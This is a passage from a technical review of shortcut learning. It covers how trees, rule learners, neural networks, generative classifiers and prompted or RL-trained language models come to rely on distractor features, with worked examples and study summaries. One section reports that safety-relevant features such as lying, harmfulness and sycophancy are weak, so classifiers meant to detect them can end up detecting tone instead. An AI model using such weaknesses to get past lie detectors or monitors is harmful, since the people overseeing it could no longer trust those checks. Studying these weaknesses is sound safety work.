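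After the split on C, splitting on a causal feature still has zero gain in both branches. A tree that stops when no split has a positive gain therefore returns the rule "1 when C". More data would eventually correct the tree in the running example, but here it only makes the tree more certain to choose the shortcut.

With 100 examples, a feature unrelated to the label has an average information gain of about 0.007 bits by chance, so a distractor at q = 0.51 would often rank below a random feature. At q = 0.6, the distractor gains about 0.029 bits and would usually rank above one. John and colleagues tested a harder parity rule, with five causal features, five random ones, no predictive distractor and 100 training examples. The error was 50%, no better than guessing. Backward elimination, which starts with all the features, reduced it to 0%. Starting with all of them helps with parity because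 removing any causal feature destroys the accuracy of a correct tree.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analyse a greedy procedure that would avoid the problem by splitting on the most influential feature, the one that most often changes the label when flipped. For a parity of two features, this builds the smallest tree, with four leaves. A tree built by splitting on correlation may instead grow exponentially large in the number of features before it does better than chance.

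In the running example, A0 has an influence of 3/8 and C has none, so a learner that splits on influence would ignore C at any agreement rate. But to measure influence, the learner needs labels for pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature. An ordinary training set may contain few such pairs, and at q = 1 it contains none that differ only in C.

### Searching for the smallest rule

Another way to avoid greedy mistakes is to examine combinations of features. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search all combinations of splits near the root and choose greedily only further down. They prove that this lookahead can do arbitrarily better than a purely greedy method. In their example, the label is a parity and the data also contain weakly predictive features. The greedy tree uses only the weak features and is right barely more than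 half the time, while the tree with lookahead finds the parity.

On ordinary datasets the difference is much smaller. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, although the gap reached ten points on some datasets. Those comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show how often the greedy trees relied on distractors.

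*Learning with Many Irrelevant Features* (Almuallim and Dietterich, 1991) introduced FOCUS, an algorithm that tries every subset of the features and keeps the smallest one that determines the label of every training example. Inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn logical rules, has a similar standard. Phua defines its goal as a rule that is complete (it covers all the positive examples) and consistent (it covers no negative ones).

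With clean labels, a single conflict example rules out "1 when C", but not every subset that contains C, since C might still replace one of the causal features. For example, FOCUS could choose C, A1, B0 and B1 until the data contain two examples that agree on all four but have different labels. An example with only A0, A1 and C equal to 1 has label 1, and changing A0 to 0 makes the label 0. If both examples are in the data, FOCUS rejects this subset. With enough varied data, only the four causal features remain.

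When the distractor C perfectly predicts the label (q = 1), the rule "1 when C" is also complete and consistent. It needs one feature instead of the true rule's four, so FOCUS chooses it. A greedy tree also puts C at the root and stops there.

John and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis task in which the data include each patient's social security number. Because every patient has a different number, it alone determines every label in the training data, so FOCUS selects it and discards the symptoms. Kohavi and John add that encoding the number as 30 binary features would not help if the diagnosis needed more than 30 other binary features.

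However, the social security number is easier to detect than C. It identifies patients in the training data but gives no useful information about new ones, so a rule based on it would fail an ordinary held-out test, while a rule based on C at q = 1 would pass.

Methods that search for the best tree usually allow some errors in exchange for a smaller tree. Babbar and colleagues minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. The smallest tree for the true rule has seven leaves and no errors, so its score is 7λ. The tree for "1 when C" has two leaves and an error rate of 1 − q, so its score is 1 − q + 2λ. The shortcut therefore scores better whenever 1 − q is less than 5λ, which means λ above 0.02 at q = 0.9 and above 0.002 at q = 0.99. An exhaustive search can select an imperfect distractor even on noise-free data, so a tester needs to know the penalty to predict the result.

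### Pruning and label noise

Learners prune because a rule that fits every training example may also fit the errors in those examples. Pruning can remove a distractor or leave it as the only feature, depending on the pruning method.

On CorrAL, Kohavi found settings for C4.5 that replaced the root with its left subtree and gave 100% accuracy. The version of ID3 that Kohavi and John used in 1997 also scored 100% without feature selection because it included a similar step. Both learners still chose the distractor first, and the repair worked because one side of the tree happened to be correct already.

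RIPPER prunes a clause by deleting literals from the end, so if C came first, RIPPER can't delete it without also deleting A0 and A1. Which literals remain depends on how RIPPER scores the shortened clauses. IREP, the earlier program that Cohen improved, scored a clause by the share of a separate pruning set that the clause alone classified correctly. At q = 0.9 with clean labels, the scores on the full distribution would be as follows.

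| Clause | IREP's score | RIPPER's score |
|---|---|---|
| C AND A0 AND A1 | 0.788 | 1 |
| C AND A0 | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.900 | 0.750 |

IREP would cut the clause back to C. After adding clauses for the remaining positive examples, it would return C OR (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1), which is right on 94.4% of all examples but only 43.75% of conflict examples. Cohen replaced the score with (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the clause covers, and this score keeps the whole clause. He made the change because IREP sometimes stopped improving as the data grew, not because of distractors. RIPPER also deletes whole clauses when this shortens the combined description of the rule and its errors, which could remove the redundant clause containing C.

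Label noise makes the causal features look weaker. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces A0's gain from 0.106 to 0.037 bits. If the distractor C matches the recorded label at rate q, noise does not weaken it, so C overtakes A0 as the root at about q = 0.61 instead of 0.69. If C instead matches the clean label at rate q, noise weakens both features about equally and the threshold stays near 0.69.

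Noise also removes the main advantage of learners that require a rule to fit every training example. A wrong label looks like an exception to the true rule, so the learner has to add literals to account for it, and it can use any distractor that separates the exception from the other examples. If two examples have identical features but different labels, no consistent rule exists.

Phua measured how much label noise hurts ordinary tree and rule learners. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 100% to 69.9% for decision trees and from 98.4% to 70.3% for RIPPER. A learner that reproduced every label, including the flipped ones, would score 70% against the clean labels, so both learners seem to have been mostly fitting the noise. Phua didn't run either learner in his separate test with distractors, so his results don't show how RIPPER's pruning handles a feature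 like C.

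## How neural networks choose between a cause and a distractor

A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights, and the same change in weight changes the output more when a feature has larger values. A network can therefore come to rely on a distractor with larger values even when a causal feature gives the right label every time. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because recording C as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 leaves its information gain, and therefore its place in the tree, unchanged.

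### A gradient worked by hand

Logistic regression is the simplest learner of this kind. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, and a causal feature always equals the label. A distractor has the values −2 and +2, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The model computes a score as a weighted sum of the two features and predicts the score's sign.

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let m be the score multiplied by the label, so that m is positive when the prediction is right. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), each example changes a weight by the product of the example's error, 1/(1 + e^m), its label, and the feature's value. The error is 0.5 at the start, close to 0 when a prediction is confident and right, and close to 1 when it is confident and wrong.

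In the first step, the causal weight changes by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and the distractor's weight by 0.5 × 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. The table shows training with a step size of 1.

| Steps taken | Causal weight | Distractor weight | Error, matching examples | Error, conflict examples | Next change in causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
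| 4 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

After one step, the model is right on every example where the distractor matches the label and wrong on every example where they conflict. The matching examples contributed 0.45 to the first change in the causal weight but only 0.10 to the second, because the distractor had already removed most of their error. The model needs nine steps to get the conflicting examples right, whereas one would have been enough without the distractor. If the agreement rate is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the model needs more than a hundred steps.

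At q = 1, the model never learns to get conflict examples right. Every training step changes the distractor's weight twice as much as the causal feature's weight, and the distractor's values are also twice as large. The distractor therefore contributes four times as much to the score and determines the prediction when the two features disagree.

In the running example, with features and labels coded as −1 and +1, the first change in each weight depends on how often the feature matches the label, so C's weight changes more than A0's when q is above 0.69, the same threshold as for trees. Doubling C's values lowers the threshold to 0.59. A network also needs hidden units that detect (A0 AND A1) or (B0 AND B1) before it can represent the true rule, but it can use C immediately.

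Most training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the batch size can affect which feature the network uses. Li and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the label. The network learned colour first, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour. Random noise in the images increased that reliance, although the noise carried no information about the label. Their theory predicts that using all the data for each step favours the shortcut, but it assumes that the network already has a separate part for each feature.

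### Starvation, simplicity and margins

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It shows that when one feature is more frequent than another within a class, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a network with 500 hidden units classifies points in two dimensions. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other forms of regularisation and a different architecture did not change this.

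Other researchers described a simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive feature with a nonlinear relationship. When two image features were equally predictive, networks typically favoured the one that a linear model could more easily read from their internal values before training.

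A third explanation concerns the solution that training approaches. If a linear model can separate the classes, logistic regression gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

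This can favour a distractor even when the data contain conflict examples. Suppose the causal feature has the values −0.2 and +0.2, the distractor has the values −1 and +1, and each example also has a private feature, such as an unusual pixel, that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Using the causal feature alone requires a weight of 5, whose square is 25. The model could instead give the distractor a weight of 1 and memorise each of k conflict examples with a private weight of size 2, so that the squared weights sum to 1 + 4k. With five conflict examples the sum is 21, so the maximum-margin solution can't use the causal feature alone. This sum depends on the number of conflict examples, not their share of the data.

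### Predictivity and availability

Size, frequency and simplicity affect a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues designed an experiment that varies availability separately from predictivity, their term for how well a feature predicts the label.

For each example, they generated a "core" number and a "shortcut" number. Each followed a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and μ set the number's predictivity, which is how often its sign matched the label. Core predictivity was always 0.9, while shortcut predictivity varied but was always lower. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction, and added the two sets of inputs together. The amplification factor controls availability, much as doubling the distractor's values did in the hand example.

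Both numbers depend on the label in this design, so neither is strictly causal, and the best classifier uses both. The numbers also had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier weights the core number about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained the networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 points that included both agreeing and conflicting values of the two numbers.

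When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased in further tests, which used a predictivity of 0.85 and a shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core.

Linear networks showed little bias. The classes in this experiment overlap, so the best weights are finite, and a linear model can eventually offset a feature's larger values with a smaller weight. This result is compatible with the hand example, where size only delayed the right answer at q = 0.9. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a lasting bias.

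Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the network favors the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core's. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the condition predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

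The same pattern appeared in images. In one test, the colour of a circle gave the shortcut value and the colour of a square gave the core value. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even when it was less predictive. On bird photographs, accuracy on conflict images improved when the bird was made larger, when patches of background were removed, or when the background's colour was removed. A full description of an image distractor therefore includes how prominent it is as well as its agreement rate.

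### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel gives a more general way to calculate which features a network learns first. For two inputs, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at each input. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other.

The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns that pattern. Eigenfunctions extend these patterns to inputs outside the training set. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the fraction of a pattern's initial error left after time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the second still has 63% of its initial error when the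 first has 1% left.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) applied this to clustered data, such as a large cluster of waterbirds on water and a small one of waterbirds on land. For a linear network, they proved that directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also derived how much each direction affects the output after training.

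The table applies the formulas to two clusters holding 45% and 5% of the data. The centres of these clusters are at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other and to the centres of the other clusters.

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalue, large cluster | Eigenvalue, small cluster | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
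| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

When examples are widely scattered, the larger cluster's final weight is 6.5 times the smaller one's, although its eigenvalue is only 1.4 times as large. When the clusters are tight, the larger cluster's eigenvalue is almost eight times the smaller one's, but its final weight is only 1.2 times as large. A network that learns a distractor quickly therefore won't necessarily still rely on it at the end of training.

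Lim and colleagues used the same analysis to test the maximum-margin explanation. One remedy for shortcuts penalises large outputs, so the model no longer maximises the margin. They showed that as the penalty grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one from squared-error training, which still depends on cluster size. Maximising the margin therefore can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

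For real datasets, they also defined availability as how closely a labelling of the examples aligns with the kernel's top eigenvectors. For a ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true one, and the same held for photographs of faces. But they chose the shortcut labellings by inspecting the network's predictions, so these results explain its behaviour after the fact. A better test used digits with a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased the measured availability.

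### Feature strength in text

It is harder to predict which property of a text is more available. A 2026 project from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this by making pairs of features compete. In one example from the write-up on the forum LessWrong, a classifier is trained on Spanish code and English prose. It can separate the two classes by language or by whether the text is code, and its answers on English code and Spanish prose show which property it used.

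The project covered 37 two-valued features, including tone, formality, capital letters and whether the text contains lies. These gave 663 usable pairs and, with each correlation tested in both directions, 1,326 contests. Language models wrote the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and checked their labels. Both features matched the label perfectly in training, so differences in predictivity could not explain the outcome.

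The project trained classifiers in two main ways. Fine-tuning updated all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Probing left the model unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to its activations (the numbers it computes internally), averaged over the passage. For each contest between two features, the researcher measured the log-odds that the classifier followed one and not the other on the unseen combinations. The researcher then gave each feature a single strength score, so that the difference between two features' scores predicts the log-odds.

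These scores, when fitted without a given pair, predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The rankings also had almost no cycles. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

A short calculation explains the probes' scores. Suppose one feature shifts the average activation by a vector a and the other shifts it by b. The training classes then differ by a + b, so the probe points roughly in that direction. On a conflict passage the two shifts oppose each other, and the probe's score is proportional to (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|². The probe therefore follows the feature with the larger shift, by the same rule of squares as in the hand example at q = 1. The choices of fine-tuned models matched the size of the shift much less closely, and these models were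 especially sensitive to marks such as a fixed phrase or a random string of characters.

The strongest features included the language of the text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. The weakest included lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned model labelled a passage "not emotional" with odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. A lie detector trained on data where lies also differ in tone may therefore learn to detect tone instead. Fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, strengthened all these safety features, particularly harmfulness.

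A single score does not fully predict which feature a model will use. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones went by mood, but a model fine-tuned to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones went by confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. The project also added examples in which the two features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. It found that the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the training data, as in the maximum-margin calculation above.

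Fine-tuned classifiers usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt named it, for instance by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they use. However, they relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. In the larger model, naming the feature worked even for lying. Naming barely affected the probes, because the instruction hardly changed the activations for the passage itself.

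In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction still affects a model after it is removed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples, each with two inputs, where the answer equalled both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. Without any instruction, the model followed the first input in 65.3% of test cases where the two rules disagreed. Training with an instruction to use the first input, then testing without it, lowered this to 54.2%. An instruction to use the second input raised accuracy under that rule from 34.7% to 51.6%.

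Gao and colleagues did much better with a method that also penalises the model for producing the training answer when the prompt names the wrong input, reaching between 96.3% and 100%. The gain was smaller on medical cases where an early suggestion had matched the diagnosis in 70% of the training examples that contained one. Accuracy with misleading suggestions rose from 37.0% to 45.2%, compared with 68.2% when there was no suggestion. An instruction in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule, unless the test also removes the instruction.

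An automated research system ran most of the Redwood project's experiments, and no one reviewed the code in detail. Its author worried most about how the passages were generated. He or she thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models, which supports that judgement, although any flaw in the passages would affect those tests too.

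### Generative and discriminative classifiers

All the classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is under each label, multiplies that by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result. It has to model the whole input, so it can't stop learning once a distractor accounts for most of the labels.

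Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks. The generative classifiers did better on all five when the test data differed from the training data or when accuracy was measured on the worst-performing group. On bird photographs, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for discriminative classifiers with ordinary training. On online comments, where mentions of demographic groups are the distractor, their worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3%, but their average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

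The gradients they measured on the comments fit the hand example. The discriminative model's gradient on majority examples soon almost vanished, while the generative model's stayed about the same size for both groups. When they trained one architecture both ways, the worst-group scores were 61.4% and 35.7%, so the architecture could not explain the difference on that dataset.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, found the opposite. They gave each film review one of two writing styles, and the style matched the sentiment in up to 90% of training examples. At 90%, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. The generative classifier also did worse on the dataset of online comments that Li, Kumar and Pathak used.

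GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective, so Kasa and colleagues also compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data. The generative network again did worse, and adding irrelevant inputs lowered its accuracy to near chance. Some models trained to generate text did better when they then predicted the label directly. On the comments, predicting the label directly raised GPT-2's worst-group accuracy to 52.9% at one model size and 54.0% at another.

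An artificial dataset from Li, Kumar and Pathak helps explain how both results are possible. The core feature is centred on the label, −1 or +1, with standard deviation σ, and the shortcut's sign matches the label 90% of the time. They used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. With enough data, a typical core value contributes 1/σ² to the classifier's score, and the shortcut contributes 0.8/0.36 = 2.2, regardless of the shortcut's scale.

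At σ = 0.15, the core's contribution is 44, so the shortcut hardly matters. At σ = 0.6, the core contributes only 2.8, and the shortcut causes errors on about 37% of conflict examples. The method gives the shortcut about twice the ideal weight at either σ, because it fits a bell curve to a feature with only two values. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments, the method did better than logistic regression at the lower σ and worse at the higher one.

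A generative classifier can thus ignore a distractor's size and still rely on it if the causal feature is noisy or the model of the inputs is poor. Naive Bayes, another generative method, kept the distractor in CorrAL because it could not represent the true rule. The conflicting results on online comments may also depend on how each group selected its models. Li, Kumar and Pathak weighted both classes equally, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its number of examples. Whether a classifier is generative therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour.

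### Rules learned from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. During the task there is no training gradient for the distractor to reduce, so the gradient argument does not apply directly. But the model still has preferences from its earlier training.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested these preferences by giving GPT-3 models prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models tended to follow sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label names could shift the choice, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. A prompted model may therefore ignore a distractor only because it already favours the intended feature. That preference would be little help with an arbitrary rule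 like (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1).

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared prompted Llama and Alpaca models with fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Each learned from either ordinary examples, which contained known shortcuts, or examples designed to exclude them. On the harder test sets, the type of examples greatly affected the fine-tuned models' performance but had very little effect on the prompted models'. However, the prompted models were less accurate overall, and they saw only a few examples each time, so they had less chance to pick up a correlation.

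More recent studies compared fine-tuning with learning from the prompt, using the same data for both. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that learning from the prompt could generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning, with some exceptions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages with known grammars so that earlier training could not have revealed the answers. Across 18 open models, fine-tuning was generally better at recognising new strings from the training language, but the two methods did equally well on other languages.

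Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that prompted and fine-tuned models assigned to strings. The probabilities were similar when both had partly learned the language but diverged as both improved. Results from prompting varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used. A test of a prompted model should therefore repeat the same rule with different feature names, and its result may not carry over to a fine-tuned version of the model.

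In the Redwood project, the strength ranking from prompts correlated at about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning, over 32 pairs. The margins from prompts were about six times smaller than those from fine-tuning, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely classify from examples. The correlation suggests some shared preferences, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests rule induction from prompts more directly. In its text game, a hidden rule determines, for example, which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. The model reads accounts of earlier attempts that contain enough information to identify the rule, mixed with accounts that follow no pattern. It then has to act on the rule for a new guardian. The irrelevant material consists of whole examples, so the game does not test whether a model ignores a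 predictive distractor feature.

The researchers scored how efficiently the models succeeded and how well they could state the rule. Seven human participants outperformed the strongest of six models by 13% on efficiency and 30% on stating the rule. Both gaps may have narrowed since, because the models included smaller ones such as GPT-5.4-mini.

Some models succeeded without being able to state the rule. On one task, two models did best when the prompt contained only some of the accounts needed to identify the rule, and got worse when the researchers added the rest. Their success rate followed the chance of guessing the right item from those already shown. This suggests they were copying from the prompt, a crude form of exemplar-based generalisation, which relies on similarity to known examples rather than on a rule. Models trained by reinforcement learning can make a similar mistake when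 they act. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), irrelevant cues lead them to call a tool.

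## Setting how strongly the distractor predicts the label

When adding a distractor to artificial data, the tester chooses q, the fraction of examples in which it matches the label. If q is 1, the test shows which feature the learner prefers when both predict the label equally well. If q is slightly below 1, the test shows whether the few examples in which the distractor doesn't match the label are enough to stop the learner from relying on it.

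### Perfect and partial agreement

A failure at q = 0.9 is more informative than a failure at q = 1. At q = 0.9 with clean labels, one example in ten contradicts the rule "1 when C", so a learner that returns this rule has overlooked evidence. At q = 1 no example contradicts the rule, so a learner that ignores C must already prefer the causal features.

The table shows what different agreement rates mean in the running example, with C's mismatches equally likely in both classes.

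| Agreement rate | Information gain of C (bits) | Conflict examples per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.908 | 10 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.524 | 100 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.186 | 250 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.029 | 400 |

Rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally informative because negating C turns one into the other. A distractor's strength is therefore how far its rate is from 0.5, and a set of distractors with an average rate of 0.5 may still contain very strong ones. Phua's two training environments, at 0.3 and 0.7, have equally strong correlations in opposite directions. The direction matters only for learners that treat a feature and its negation differently, such as a rule learner that does not allow negated literals.

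The direction of the correlation affects which examples count as conflict examples. At q = 0.1, C = 1 predicts label 0, so the conflict examples are the 10% in which C equals the label. A tester who treated every mismatch between C and the label as a conflict would wrongly count the other 90% instead.

The number of conflict examples depends on the size of the training set as well as on q. A set of 100 examples at q = 0.9 contains about ten conflict examples, as does a set of 1,000 at q = 0.99. Their number can matter more than their share, so a tester who changes q should report how many there were.

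### Search cues at different strengths

*Spurious Tool Use* varied the strength of a distractor while training a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's successful attempts more likely. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 maths problems from the DeepMath set, where the researchers expected it to use Python. They added a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue is a distractor because the content of the question determines which tool is useful.

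They then gave the trained model each maths problem twice, with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched. This is equivalent to flipping C while holding A0, A1, B0 and B1 fixed. Any consistent difference comes from the cue, because the problem is the same.

One cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, raised the search rate on DeepMath problems by 21.7 percentage points, from 1.7% to 23.4%. A marker resembling a web-index entry raised the rate by 19.9 points on DeepMath and 39.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model had not trained on. A "reference" tag raised it by 7.7 points on DeepMath and 20.1 points on GSM8K.

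An unneeded search doesn't always make the answer wrong. Accuracy on DeepMath was 56.4% with the reference tag and 57.8% without it, so a test that checked only final answers could easily have missed the shortcut. The training reward had the same weakness because it depended only on the final answer.

For the answer-tag cue, the researchers also varied the share of cued training examples that called for search.

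| Share of cued examples that called for search | Rise in searches on DeepMath (points) | Rise in searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect seems to disappear between 80% and 70%. The differences in the bottom three rows are probably noise, because a cue at test time also changed how often models trained without any cue searched, by up to about two points in either direction.

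These shares equal the agreement rate only if half of all training examples had the cue. If every factual question kept its cue and the researchers added cues to some maths problems, shares of 70% and 80% would give agreement rates of 0.79 and 0.88. The threshold of 0.69 for trees in the running example comes from comparing C with A0, so it is close to 70% only by coincidence.

The strength test used a single cue, and every condition had one training run of only 30 steps. A second run at 75% or 80% might well change the threshold. The researchers leave open whether the same threshold would hold for other cues or longer training.

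### What the model had learned and what the cue meant

In a reversed version of the experiment, the researchers added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems instead. These cues barely increased the use of Python on factual questions. The notebook header lowered it by 0.3 points, and a "code" tag raised it by 0.7. A third cue, the line that opens many Python scripts, raised it by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

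The researchers' explanation is that the model may have linked a cue to a tool only where it had learned to use the tool well. During training, its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

They then swapped the cues to check whether the cues' meaning could explain the difference instead. Search-like cues on the maths problems still did not clearly increase Python use. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, far less than the search-like cues had. A cue therefore seems to affect tool use only if the tool is well learned and the cue's meaning suits it.

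The evidence for competence is weaker than the evidence for meaning, because it comes from comparing only two tasks, which differ in other ways. For example, the untrained model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath problems, so it may have needed Python less than it needed search. The result still gives testers a reason to be cautious about early tests, because a learner that ignores a distractor before it has learned the task may start using it later.

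The researchers also tried to fix this by penalising unnecessary tool calls. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the training reward by 0.5. The search rate on maths problems then dropped to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. However, these problems never need a search, so a model that had simply become reluctant to search would have done equally well.

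### Patterns in post-training data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied the strength of spurious patterns across more tasks and training methods. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, to answer questions about documents, solve maths problems and follow instructions. They built nine training sets, each with its own pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers to document questions. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

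The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, while DPO and KTO also use bad answers and train the model to prefer the good ones. Training three models on nine datasets with each method at two levels produced 162 trained models.

More contamination often lowered accuracy, though on maths problems accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Accuracy on document questions fell most when the correct response to all the affected examples was "no answer". DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on maths but worse on most of the document tasks, where they scored about 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for supervised fine-tuning.

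The 10% and 90% in this study are the shares of pairs in which the good answer contains the pattern, not agreement rates. The pattern appears nowhere else. At 10%, its presence or absence matches correctness for both answers in those pairs and for one of the two answers in the other pairs, so the agreement rate is 0.55. At 90%, the agreement rate is 0.95. The two levels differ in how common the pattern is, but at both, a learner never sees a bad answer that contains it.

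This may be one reason for the mixed results. Another is that supervised fine-tuning uses only the good answers, so the model can learn to copy the pattern but cannot learn that it separates good answers from bad ones. Shuieh and colleagues also measured overall accuracy instead of testing the same question with and without the pattern. A model that has seen "no answer" in 90% of its training examples may refuse too often without relying on any distractor in the question.

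### Why one correlation number is not enough

Two training sets can have the same correlation between distractor and label but contain different combinations of features. Dasgupta and colleagues designed a protocol around these combinations. In their example, green objects are labelled "dax" and purple objects "fep", so shape is the distractor. The test item is always a green circle, which the learner has not seen in training.

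| Condition | "Dax" in training | "Fep" in training | Agreement rate of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | 1 |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | 0.5 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles, equally often | 0.75 |

The learner's answer in the cue-conflict condition shows whether it finds colour or shape easier to use. Dasgupta and colleagues define *feature-level bias* as accuracy on the test item minus 0.5. This bias runs from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to 0.5, when it always follows the causal feature.

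The zero-shot condition is a baseline. Every training object is a diamond, so shape cannot predict the label. A learner that has understood that colour determines the label should call the green circle a dax.

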